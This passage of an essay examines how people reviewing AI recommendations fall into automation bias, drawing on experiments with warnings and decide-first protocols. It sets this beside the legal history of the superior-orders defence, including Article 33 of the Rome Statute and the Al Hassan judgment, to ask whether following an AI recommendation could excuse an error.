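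The easiest remedy is to warn people that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments on a made-up disease. Participants judged whether a patient was ill by deciding whether an image contained more dark or light cells. An AI label above each image was right in 50 of 60 cases. It was always wrong for one kind of image, in which the cells were split 60 to 40 in favour of a particular colour.

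In the first experiment, 175 students were divided into three groups. One was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one that 80% were correct, and one nothing about its accuracy. On the images where the AI was wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time respectively. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the task, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The difference between the first two groups, which had received the same information in different words, could have been due to chance.

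A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the same kind of image in the second experiment, with 198 adults. The error rate was about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 243 people, the benefit almost disappeared. Warned participants made errors on 32% of these images and unwarned participants on 35%. A group with no AI made errors on 4%.

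Lack of awareness can't be the main reason the warning did so little the second time. More than 80% of participants in both AI groups said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on images that people without an AI almost always got right. Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which recommendations to doubt.

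People also kept making the errors after Vicente and Matute switched the AI off. Those who had used it without a warning got 24% of these images wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. The warning may be more useful for limiting what people learn from a faulty system than for stopping them from following it. This complicates the defence of having followed a recommendation, because a reviewer may repeat a system's mistake in a case where it gave no recommendation.

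In *AI Knows Best?*, adding written reasoning to the AI's label made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. A system can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer, though good reasoning would presumably help a reviewer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A more demanding remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's recommendation. If the two differ, reviewers may look at the evidence again.

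In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) studied 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement. An expert panel had decided that silence alone was not enough evidence for that conclusion.

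Half of the recommendations were misleading. Trainees who decided before seeing the advice copied both parts of a misleading recommendation in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the advice first. They chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group. When the recommendation was good, deciding first made no statistically clear difference (65.2% against 66.2%).

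That is a good result for an office where half the advice is bad. When bad advice is rarer, even a small loss of accuracy on the other cases matters. If Yan's percentages held for the 1,000 benefits claims, with wrong advice on 10, deciding first would prevent between one and two errors on those 10, but a loss of one percentage point on the other 990 would add about 10 errors. The one-point difference may be due to chance, and Yan did not design the experiment to rule out a small loss. But an organisation with an accurate system would need to rule one out before adopting the method.

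*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, gives some reason to worry that reviewers may gain less from good advice if they judge the case themselves first. Clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when they used an AI as a second opinion after their own, and 85% when they consulted it first. The last two scores were not significantly different overall, but clinicians who consulted the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians generally gained by using its advice.

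In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. Participants had help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version of the task, they saw the AI's answer beside the photographs. In another, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

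When the AI wrongly contradicted people who had already decided correctly, about 84% of them kept their answer. However, for about a quarter of the AI's errors, participants had made the same mistake themselves, so nothing appeared on the screen and they did not look again. People ended up agreeing with about 38% of the AI's errors under this arrangement, compared with about 28% when they saw its verdict from the start. They did better under this arrangement on pairs that the AI got right, and overall accuracy was about the same under both.

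The defence of having followed a recommendation is harder to make when the person and the system make the same error. If a border officer decides alone that two faces match, and the system then does not flag a mismatch, the officer has not followed a recommendation and can say only that the system failed to correct a mistake.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians in a study where the AI got steadily worse. The study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), is summarised in Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, those who had formed their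 own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

With so few physicians, the 13-point difference may not mean that deciding first does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. The physicians were still right more than half the time when the AI was always wrong, so they were not simply copying it. But most failed to recognise, or at least report, that it had broken down. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. The test was unusual in that it covered a single diagnostic skill, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and the researchers had deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw in the last stage. Systems in everyday use also tend to fail less abruptly, which could make the failure harder to notice.

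Yan's trainees had all the evidence they needed in a written scenario, and many could work out the answer. Making a first judgment protects reviewers much less when their own judgment is unreliable. This may explain some of the difference between the two results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Whether a particular reviewer could have caught the error

To tell whether a reviewer could have caught a particular error, it is more useful to know how similar people judge the same case without the system's advice than to know a rate for a whole group, which can't show this. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unassisted people got 96% of the crucial images right, so almost anyone who followed the AI's wrong advice on those images could have seen the error. Yet people with the AI's advice answered wrongly about a third of the time. An error can be easy to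 see and still be one that many ordinary people would make, so a reviewer's accuser and defender could both cite this experiment.

Other errors are too hard for most reviewers to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. In the main comparison, the AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, or roughly three in ten of the AI's errors. On the rest of its errors, a typical participant did not have the correct answer either.

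Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where they were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions would be too hard for most specialists, so a qualified reviewer in a familiar field should do better. But employers often buy a system because it outperforms the people who will review it, and its remaining errors may be the ones those people find hardest to spot.

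Neely suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors among real cases and measuring how many they catch. After an accident, the results would also help in judging a reviewer who missed an error. It is hard to argue that nobody could have noticed the error if the reviewer's colleagues catch nine out of ten planted errors of the same type, but the reviewer has a much better excuse if they catch one in ten. The comparison would mislead unless the planted errors resembled the real one and were about as rare.

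Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they notice. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful review of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Researchers have studied time and knowledge much more than authority. Participants in these experiments could usually reject the advice with a click or a keypress, with no patient waiting and no manager to ask why. A nurse or caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to depart from a recommendation may spot an error just as readily but still let it through.

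## The superior-orders defence in law and ethics

The superior-orders defence is the plea that a person should escape punishment because a superior ordered the act. Defendants have used it since at least 1474, when 28 judges from allied towns tried Peter von Hagenbach for murder, rape and other crimes. Hagenbach had governed territory on the Upper Rhine for Duke Charles of Burgundy, and his representative argued that a soldier had no standing to question the duke's demands. According to Lippman (2001), in *Humanitarian Law*, the judges replied that this defence was contrary to the law of God and had Hagenbach executed.

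The plea has lasted because soldiers face a dilemma. Armies train them to obey at once and punish them if they refuse, but the law of war may punish them if they obey. They also know less than their commanders, and even commanders find the law difficult. *Defense of Superior Orders Before Military Commissions* (Insco, 2003) quotes a senior US Army officer who was convinced after a training exercise that the first person to take to another war would be a lawyer.

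### Three rules for the soldier who obeys

The international lawyer Lassa Oppenheim set out the rule most generous to soldiers in a 1906 treatise. Under this rule, if soldiers commit violations on their commanders' orders, only the commanders are responsible, and the enemy may not punish the soldiers. Oppenheim wrote it into the British military manual of 1914, and the US Army adopted it with slight changes.

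Lippman describes a wartime debate about this rule. Sir Graham Bower, a former naval commander, defended it in 1915 because subordinates seldom know enough to judge an order. Even an order that looks illegal may be a lawful reprisal, which is an otherwise forbidden act meant to make an enemy obey the laws of war again. Hugh Bellot, later secretary of the British government's war crimes commission, replied that the rule would leave only the Kaiser to answer for German war crimes, and that no international tribunal was likely to try him. Oppenheim's rule also protects a soldier who knows that the order is criminal.

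Bellot's problem returned in 1945. Minow points out in *Living Up to Rules* that Nazi Germany had made Hitler's orders the supreme law, so everyone else could claim to have followed them. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, under which the Allies tried the surviving Nazi leaders, therefore ruled out the defence. An order could not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the punishment because of it. Garraway, a member of the British delegation that later helped negotiate the statute of the International Criminal Court, recounts how the Allies arrived at this wording (*In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, Articles of War, 2024). They had been debating compromises when the Soviet negotiator, Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether it was even proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out a superior's order.

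Lawyers call the Nuremberg rule "absolute liability", and the United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda adopted it in the 1990s. The name is a little misleading, since defendants could still deny having the required intent. Insco objects that the rule assumes illegal orders are easy to recognise. That assumption was fair for the Nuremberg defendants but is harsh for a private. Takemura, in *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015), likewise attributes the strictness of the international tribunals to the gravity of the crimes and the seniority of the defendants.

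National courts have more often used a rule between these two. Soldiers may assume that their orders are lawful, and obedience is a defence unless they knew the order was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful. A manifestly unlawful order is one so plainly illegal that anyone in the soldier's position should have recognised it.

The three rules did not simply replace one another. A court in the Cape Colony applied the test of manifest illegality in 1900, six years before Oppenheim's treatise, when it acquitted a soldier named Smith who had shot a civilian on a superior's order in a dispute over a missing bridle. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, argues that courts have applied the same idea all along, excusing subordinates in a rigid hierarchy who fail to see a crime that isn't obvious. On this view, the Nuremberg judges could apply an absolute rule only because the crimes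 before them were so obvious. Garraway similarly doubts that any case decided under the Nuremberg wording would have ended differently under the International Criminal Court's more lenient current rule.

### When courts have found an order manifestly unlawful

After the First World War, Germany's Supreme Court in Leipzig tried a small number of Germans for war crimes. In 1921 it tried Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had torpedoed the hospital ship *Dover Castle* in 1917 on orders from the German Admiralty. The Admiralty accused the Allies of using hospital ships for military purposes and presented the attacks as reprisals. The court acquitted Neumann because he believed the order was lawful and had done no more than it required.

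The *Llandovery Castle* case ended differently. Helmut Patzig's submarine sank the ship in 1918 and then fired on the lifeboats. Patzig was out of reach, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt. The judges accepted that subordinates need not question orders and can assume they are legal, unless everyone, including the accused, knows that an order is against the law. They sentenced both officers to four years in prison. Unlike Neumann, who had been given a reason why his attack might be lawful, Dithmar and Boldt could not have been given any reason that made it lawful to kill defenceless people in lifeboats.

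German law at the time made a subordinate liable for obeying a criminal order only if he actually knew it was criminal, and Vallini reads the obviousness of the crime as evidence that the two officers did know. Later courts turned obviousness into a separate test, so soldiers can now lose the defence even if they sincerely thought the order was lawful.

The best-known description of that test comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab citizens who were returning to the village of Kafr Qasim, unaware that the army had brought forward a curfew. The police had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. A military court convicted eight of them and wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it, which a person can see without legal training. Most other units with the same orders had held their fire, which is strong evidence that people in the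 same position could recognise the order as unlawful. The authorities later cut the sentences, and all eight were free by 1960.

In 1971, an American court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley said that his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied. On appeal, Calley's lawyers objected that the trial judge had told the jury to consider what a person of ordinary understanding would have known, when some soldiers have less. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the judges held that this made no difference, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that it was illegal to slaughter defenceless civilians. They therefore did not have to decide how to treat a slow-witted soldier who receives a less obviously criminal order.

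The Supreme Court of Canada went further in the defendant's favour in the case of Imre Finta. Prosecutors accused Finta, a former captain in the Hungarian gendarmerie, of helping to confine, rob and deport 8,617 Jews from Szeged in 1944. A jury acquitted him, and the court upheld the acquittal by four votes to three in 1994. The majority accepted the test of manifest illegality but added that a person could be excused for obeying even a manifestly unlawful order if threats had left them no moral choice.

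The jury in Finta's case had also heard about wartime newspapers that presented Jews as a danger to Hungary, which might have made the deportations seem lawful. Canada's Parliament ruled out that argument in 2000 by barring defendants from basing a belief that an order was lawful on information that encouraged inhumane acts against the victims' group. Without this limit, people who commit an atrocity could be excused because of the propaganda that helped to bring it about.

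Courts have ruled on borderline orders less often, and their rulings on clear crimes such as massacres give little guidance to a soldier who receives a doubtful order. In the High Command trial of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered the case of German generals who had passed on orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications. The law was unclear, and the tribunal declined to treat the orders as manifestly criminal. *Obeying Restraints* (2011) reports the legal scholar Mark Osiel's worry that courts have clarified so little of the law of war that the test catches only the most extreme cases.

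### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) operates under the *Rome Statute*, a treaty negotiated in 1998. Under Article 33, an order does not relieve a defendant of responsibility unless the defendant meets all three of the article's conditions.

(a) *The person was under a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.* This condition concerns the person's relationship to the superior, not the particular order. Few legal systems require people to obey criminal orders, so hardly anyone could meet the condition if it required a legal duty to carry out the order itself. It excludes people who choose to take instructions from someone with no authority over them. Vallini gives an example from Italian law, which has a similar requirement. The captain of an Italian civilian ship rescued 101 people at sea, then obeyed a self-described Libyan customs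 officer who told him to hand them over to Libyan patrol boats. The courts convicted the captain, who was not in any chain of command that included the officer.

(b) *The person did not know that the order was unlawful.* This depends on what the defendant actually knew. Insco, writing about American law, noted that a soldier might know an order was illegal even though its illegality was not manifest, and might still try to use the defence. Under condition (b), the defence would fail in that case.

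(c) *The order was not manifestly unlawful.* In its first judgment on Article 33, the ICC asked whether the illegality would be "obvious and self-evident to a reasonable person in the circumstances". The defendant's own beliefs don't matter. Vallini argues that the reasonable person should have the defendant's role and the training that goes with it, and face the same pressures. On this view, a general could seldom use the defence, while a badly trained conscript sometimes could.

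The article's second paragraph declares all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. Ceccaroni (2026) defends this distinction in *Neither Heroes nor Perpetrators*, arguing that a crime against humanity is visibly wrong because it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, whereas a war crime takes place amid violence that the law otherwise permits. To recognise a war crime, a soldier may have to judge whether an attack was militarily necessary or did too much damage.

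Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, gives a less principled explanation in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. Some delegations in Rome wanted no defence at all, while others, led by the United States, wanted a limited one, chiefly out of concern for their own soldiers. The compromise gave each side a paragraph. A compromise can produce a sensible rule, but Ceccaroni's own examples suggest that this one is too sweeping. A clerk may receive an order to register the members of an ethnic group, or to arrange transport for people who are supposedly moving for their own safety. The order may serve a crime against humanity without looking criminal to the clerk. Ceccaroni would rely on the ICC's prosecutor not to bring such cases, but that gives the clerk no right to an acquittal if the prosecutor brings one anyway.

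### The Al Hassan judgment

The ICC first discussed Article 33 in June 2024, in the trial of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz. He had worked with the Islamic police in Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013, while the armed groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb controlled the city. According to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024), a majority of the judges convicted him of some of the war crimes and crimes against humanity he was charged with.

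The discussion of superior orders begins on page 815 of the 822-page judgment. The judges found that they could dismiss the plea solely because the defence had done so little to support it, but they still interpreted the article. By discussing it at all, they implied that a rebel group's orders can count even without a recognised state behind them. Langmack approves, because a group that controls a city can punish disobedience as severely as a government can.

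Their other two conclusions attracted more criticism. They held that Article 33 covers only people who *commit* a crime, not those who assist or contribute to one. They relied on the article's wording, which refers to a crime that "has been committed by a person", and on another provision of the statute, which uses "commits" for one particular form of responsibility. Under this reading, a soldier who shoots a prisoner on a superior's order might have a defence that is unavailable to the soldier who drove the prisoner to the shooting.

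Langmack answers that the statute generally uses "commit" more broadly. For example, it gives people suspected of having "committed" a crime the right to remain silent, and nobody thinks that suspected accomplices lack that right. Earlier drafts of Article 33 referred to a person's "conduct", and Langmack finds no recorded reason for the change. Ceccaroni adds that soldiers far from the crime are the least likely to see that their orders are unlawful. Vallini suggests, more charitably, that the judges were thinking of a subordinate who misuses a lawful order. A soldier might deliver weapons as ordered, then leave them for a gang that uses them in a massacre. That soldier doesn't need or deserve a superior-orders defence. But under the judges' wording, soldiers who deliver the weapons exactly as ordered, with no idea what they are for, would also lose the defence.

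The judges also held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct amounts to a crime against humanity. This has some logic, since the same act can hardly be obviously unlawful under one legal label but not under another. Langmack replies that paragraph 2 was a diplomatic concession, not a finding that all such orders are obviously unlawful. Some crimes against humanity depend on difficult legal judgments, such as whether a detention violates fundamental rules of international law.

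According to the International Crimes Database, both sides withdrew their appeals in December 2024, so the judgment is final and no appeal court will review these passages. Since the judges did not need them to decide the case, later judges have good reason to reconsider the questions.

### Orders that guide and orders that coerce

Vallini separates two ways in which an order can lead someone to commit a crime. A *guiding* order gives subordinates information about the situation, or about what they may or must do in it. A *coercive* order pressures them, either through fear of the consequences of refusing or through a trained habit of obeying. Most orders do some of both, but the law treats the two effects differently.

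An order can mislead a soldier about the facts. Vallini imagines a pilot who bombs a site that a superior has described as a weapons depot, but where only civilians live. The pilot can plead mistake of fact, which is separate from the superior-orders defence and would work just as well if the false information had come from somewhere else.

More often, a guiding order misleads a soldier about the law. In Insco's example, an artillery soldier knowingly fires on a museum but believes it is a lawful target. Ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse, partly because every defendant could claim it and partly because people would have less reason to learn the law. Article 32 of the Rome Statute keeps this rule and names Article 33 as an exception. Insco thinks the exception is safe because the law still presumes that the officer who gave the order knew the rules, and holds that officer responsible,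 which gives officers a strong reason to learn them.

Duress is a separate plea based on fear, and it does not require an order. Vallini explains that a soldier who risks only a lawful and proportionate penalty for insubordination cannot plead duress, but one who faces a firing squad might. As Coco notes in Armed Groups and International Law's *Al Hassan Symposium* (2025), the ICC also requires the danger to be imminent, so belonging to an organisation with a brutal system of discipline is not enough.

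The case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, shows how duress differs from superior orders. He helped shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in 1995, and said that when he first refused, his commander told him to line up with the victims. He knew that the order was criminal, so a superior-orders defence would have failed even under Article 33 of the Rome Statute. His real plea was duress, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected in 1997 by three votes to two. The majority held that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people. Antonio Cassese, who dissented, wrote that a soldier should have the defence only if he first refused the order and then obeyed because of a threat to life or limb. The Rome Statute, adopted the following year, allows duress as a defence without an exception for killing.

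Trained obedience is harder to classify. Armies drill soldiers to respond before they think, because hesitation in battle can get people killed. Vallini calls the result "instinctive obedience" and distinguishes it from obedience out of fear, in which a person weighs the consequences of refusing. He admits that courts will find the two very hard to tell apart, and that soldiers themselves may not know why they obeyed.

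Training affects how much ignorance the law excuses, but it does not excuse a soldier who knows that an act is criminal, because that knowledge is a strong reason to stop. Ordinary citizens who break a law they haven't heard of are usually to blame for not finding out about it, and professionals even more so. Soldiers in a strict hierarchy have little time or authority to make enquiries, so the law requires them only to notice when an order is manifestly unlawful. Conditions (b) and (c) of Article 33 treat ignorance leniently because of the duty to obey in condition (a).

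One danger of this reasoning is that it gives the best excuse to soldiers whose army has done most to stop them from thinking. An Italian military court came close to accepting such an excuse in 1948, when it tried Herbert Kappler, an SS officer who had organised the massacre of 335 people in the Ardeatine caves outside Rome. The judges said that a man with Kappler's habit of prompt obedience might not have known that Hitler's order for the reprisal was unlawful, but they still gave him a life sentence for killings that went beyond the order. Vallini calls the argument untenable because the massacre was so plainly criminal. The test of manifest illegality exists to rule out the excuse in such cases.

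Whichever of these is the basis for the defence, Vallini insists that the order can only excuse the subordinate, never justify the crime. If it could justify the crime, a woman who killed a soldier who had been ordered to rape her could be guilty of murder, since there is no right of self-defence against a justified attack. The officer who gave the order might also escape punishment, because he would have ordered something lawful. An excuse avoids both results because it protects only the person who obeyed.

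### What Milgram's experiment shows about blame

In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments at Yale University to see how far ordinary people would obey an order to hurt someone. In the version he published in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 40 men believed they were giving a stranger in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer to a question. The shocks were fake. When a man hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue, and 26 of the 40 went on to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

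About two thirds of the men in Milgram's experiment obeyed to the end, which makes it hard to believe that only unusually cruel people carry out cruel orders. A judge who thinks "I would never have done that" should be less confident. But a failing is not excusable just because it is common. Most drivers break the speed limit at times, and a court will still blame one who kills a pedestrian while speeding. Fourteen of Milgram's men refused to finish, so refusal was possible, and nobody had threatened any of the men.

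Obedience also depended greatly on the situation. In later versions of the experiment, only about a fifth of the men obeyed fully when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. When two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, four of 40 went to the end. These results support a defendant's excuse to the extent that nobody nearby objected. They also suggest that a soldier who refuses openly may keep more than one comrade from committing a crime.

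Vallini cites Milgram's work to illustrate the guiding side of an order, and the details fit well. The experimenter assured the men that the shocks would cause no permanent damage and that he took responsibility. Jerry Burger and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and reported in *In Their Own Words* (2011) that participants refused whenever the experimenter used the bluntest instruction, telling them they had no other choice. People seemed to go on much more because someone they trusted told them it was all right than because someone commanded them. But a volunteer in a university laboratory is in a very different position from a conscript, and the experiment can't show how strongly drill, loyalty to comrades and the threat of prison affect someone who has lived with them for months.

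If obedience comes so easily, the threat of punishment may not prevent many crimes. After reviewing the psychology, Minow doubts that a rule of individual responsibility changes what soldiers do. She would still keep the defence narrow to uphold that ideal, but would rely mainly on commanders and the way armies are organised to prevent crimes. Her opening example suggests that threats can sometimes work. In 1945, the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg sent word to General August Schmidthuber that he would have him hanged as a war criminal if the general carried out an order to massacre the Jews of the Budapest ghetto. By Minow's account, Schmidthuber backed down, and more than 60,000 people survived. But he was a general with time to think, his army was losing, and few soldiers receive a personal warning.

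### Whether an order can make the act right

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that obedience can sometimes justify an act, not merely excuse it. He considers a soldier whose legitimate government orders him to fight in a war that is in fact unjust, and compares the soldier to a jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent. If the trial was fair, the jailer should normally carry out the sentence anyway, because a legal system could not work if every official enforced only the verdicts he agreed with. Similarly, if the government used a decent procedure and honestly tried to decide whether the war was just, the soldier can have a duty to fight even though the government was mistaken, and he then does nothing wrong by fighting.

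This is a strong claim about justification because it covers even soldiers who correctly believe that the war is unjust. It applies only if the government has real authority, its procedure is reasonably good at reaching the right answer, and the mistake is honest, so it could not cover any of Hitler's soldiers.

Jeff McMahan rejects this kind of argument in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people who defend themselves against an unjust attack have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and that the attackers can't remove that right by setting up institutions among themselves and promising to obey them. A soldier may have strong obligations to his government, but they don't justify killing innocent people who never agreed to those obligations. McMahan accepts that many soldiers in unjust wars have excuses, because their governments deceived or threatened them, and he does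 not think the law should punish them merely for taking part.

The comparison with the jailer is weakest here, because the prisoner lived under the court's authority and had a chance to answer the charge, while the foreign soldiers and civilians who die in an unjust war had no hearing before the government that decided to attack them. Estlund could reply that a wrongly convicted prisoner never agreed to suffer for the court's mistake either, and that most people still don't want jailers to free whomever they like. But many people would think a jailer had done something terrible if he executed a prisoner he knew was innocent, however fair the trial.

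Estlund is more convincing about soldiers who are unsure. A private who disagrees with an elected government about a war may well be the mistaken one, and an army whose members each follow their own judgment endangers everyone, including that government. Soldiers therefore have a good reason to treat an honest government's decision as evidence that the war is just. This does not show that the decision binds soldiers who know it is wrong, and McMahan denies that it does.

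Neither philosopher's argument would have helped Calley, since no honest procedure could have led to the conclusion that killing the villagers of My Lai was right. They would disagree about someone like Insco's artillery soldier, at least if Estlund's reasoning extends to orders given during a war. If the officer made an honest and careful mistake about the museum, Estlund could say that the soldier was right to fire. McMahan would say that the soldier wronged anyone killed inside and has only an excuse.

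## Whether a recommendation can count as an order

Suppose that the artillery soldier fires on the museum because a targeting system proposed its coordinates, and no officer ordered the attack. Cullen (2026) argues in *Rules of engagement*, an essay on military AI, that doing what an AI instructed would not in principle deflect responsibility, because "just following orders" has been no defence since the Second World War. The conclusion is probably right, but the premise is too broad, because Article 33 of the Rome Statute still excuses some soldiers who obey orders.

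Article 33 covers only international crimes, so a doctor or judge accused of an ordinary professional error cannot use it as a defence. Its conditions are still a useful test for such errors, because they set out what must be true before lawyers will treat obedience as an excuse.

### A superior and a duty to obey

The article, as quoted in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* (Garraway, 1999), applies to orders "of a Government or of a superior, whether military or civilian". According to Vallini, the judges in the Al Hassan case understood orders as explicit or implied demands, spoken or written, on particular people or on people with particular functions. A demand needs someone with the standing to make it, so wording such as "engage" or "shut down engine 1" does not by itself make a message on a screen a demand, even if it looks like one. For example, a driver who ignores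 a satnav's "turn left" has not disobeyed anyone.

An order should have to come from a person, so that someone remains responsible for the crime. When a soldier has the defence, the superior who ordered the crime is still liable under a separate provision of the Rome Statute. A computer can't stand trial, so if its output counted as an order, the soldier could have the defence and no one would be responsible. Cullen asks who is responsible if the soldier lacks the information or agency to challenge a target that an AI selected. It has to be a person who chose, tested or deployed the system, or who told the soldier to rely on it.

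The duty to obey is an even clearer obstacle. A recommendation leaves the decision to the reviewer, so the reviewer has no duty to obey it. Employees do have a duty to follow reasonable instructions, but they owe it to their employer, not the software. Even that duty might not be enough for the International Criminal Court (ICC). Vallini notes that, in the Al Hassan judges' view, a civilian hierarchy counts only if it resembles a military one, which would exclude most offices and hospitals.

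Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also distinguish advice from compulsion, though their subject is human dignity, not criminal defences. They object to weapons that select and attack targets without a person's involvement, even if those weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, and an autonomous weapon takes away the choice not to kill. George Orwell made that choice in the Spanish Civil War when he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

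Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a decision-support system does not give orders. Soldiers may feel they have to defer to it, but they keep "the formal capacity to second-guess or override" its recommendation. Soldiers already act under fear and pressure from their comrades, and the law still considers them free enough to bear criminal responsibility. This supports the view that advice isn't an order, but the pressure to follow advice might still excuse some people, because the law also allows soldiers some excuses, including duress. Someone with only 20 seconds to decide may also get little use from a formal capacity to refuse.

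### What the reviewer did not know

A recommendation is most like an order in how it affects what a person believes. Vallini explains that an order reassures people in a frightening situation by giving them a clear rule, and lets them feel that someone else is responsible. The students who said that an automated aid let them "off-load responsibility" described much the same relief.

But orders and recommendations usually produce different mistakes. Article 33 is for soldiers who know what they are doing but don't realise it is unlawful. Vallini thinks orders seldom mislead soldiers about the facts, because a commander normally wants subordinates to know what they are attacking. The usual problem with a decision-support system is a false fact, such as the wrong engine, aircraft or face. A soldier who thinks the museum is an ammunition store has made a mistake of fact, like the pilot with the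 false weapons depot, and doesn't need the superior-orders defence.

Some systems also produce legal conclusions, such as "valid military target" or "not entitled to benefit". If the soldier knows that the building is a museum but accepts the system's label of "valid target", that is the kind of mistake Article 33 was written to cover, and the soldier may well meet its condition of not knowing that the attack was unlawful. But the law is lenient about that ignorance because soldiers have to obey quickly and have little authority to ask questions. The same ignorance is harder to excuse in a reviewer, whose job is to ask questions.

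### Whether a coordinate can be manifestly unlawful

An order to shoot prisoners describes the crime, but a coordinate doesn't show whether the target is a museum or an ammunition store, and a name doesn't show whether the person is a fighter or a baker. If courts looked only at the system's output, they would almost never find it manifestly unlawful. Soldiers would be safer from prosecution the less information they saw, so an army could protect its gunners by removing the explanations.

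Scores have the same problem. NarxCare is software that gives American patients three-digit scores for their risk of misusing drugs or overdosing. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, reports that its developer concedes refining its "black-box" algorithms with health records, court records and histories of sexual trauma, among other sources. A doctor who sees a high score can't tell whether a past assault helped to raise it. If counting the assault against the patient were unlawful discrimination, the doctor would not learn of it from the screen.

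Courts can look beyond the output, however, because the ICC's test is what would be obvious to a reasonable person *in the circumstances*, which include whatever else the person can see. If live video shows children queuing outside the building, the attack may be manifestly unlawful even though the coordinate alone was not. This reasoning doesn't apply to a gunner 20 kilometres away who has only the coordinate.

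For that gunner, it makes more sense to judge the rule that turns outputs into attacks. The border police at Kafr Qasim were following a rule to shoot anyone who broke the curfew, and the court found the rule itself manifestly unlawful. Similarly, an order to fire on every coordinate the system produces, without checking what is there, could be manifestly unlawful even if no single coordinate is. The gunner would only need to notice that nobody was checking, and could do so without understanding the algorithm. A rule to fire only on coordinates that an intelligence officer and a lawyer have approved would look responsible, and the gunner could reasonably trust it. Many real rules will fall between these two.

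*Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, by the legal scholar Walker-Munro, discusses an Australian statute that handles opaque outputs better than Article 33. The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 protects a person who obeyed an unlawful order only if they did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. This can be stricter than Article 33, because a fact can be easy to discover without being obvious. A gunner cannot tell from a coordinate alone that a strike is unlawful, but might find out by calling an observer. A gunner with half an hour and a working radio would therefore have a weaker defence than one under fire.

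Walker-Munro therefore argues that soldiers must be able to check what a system tells them, for example against aerial or satellite surveillance, before anyone issues an order based on it. In his account, the duty to disobey requires soldiers to be aware that an order might be unlawful and willing to enquire. He expects more checking when nobody is about to use force and there is more time.

His advice on trust is less convincing. He compares these systems to an aircraft's autopilot, which passengers trust without understanding, and recommends teaching soldiers how a system reaches its decisions so that they trust it more. He also warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. People readily accept wrong recommendations, so training that mainly increased soldiers' trust could make them worse at the enquiries he wants them to make.

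### Advice, orders to follow the system, and penalties for overriding it

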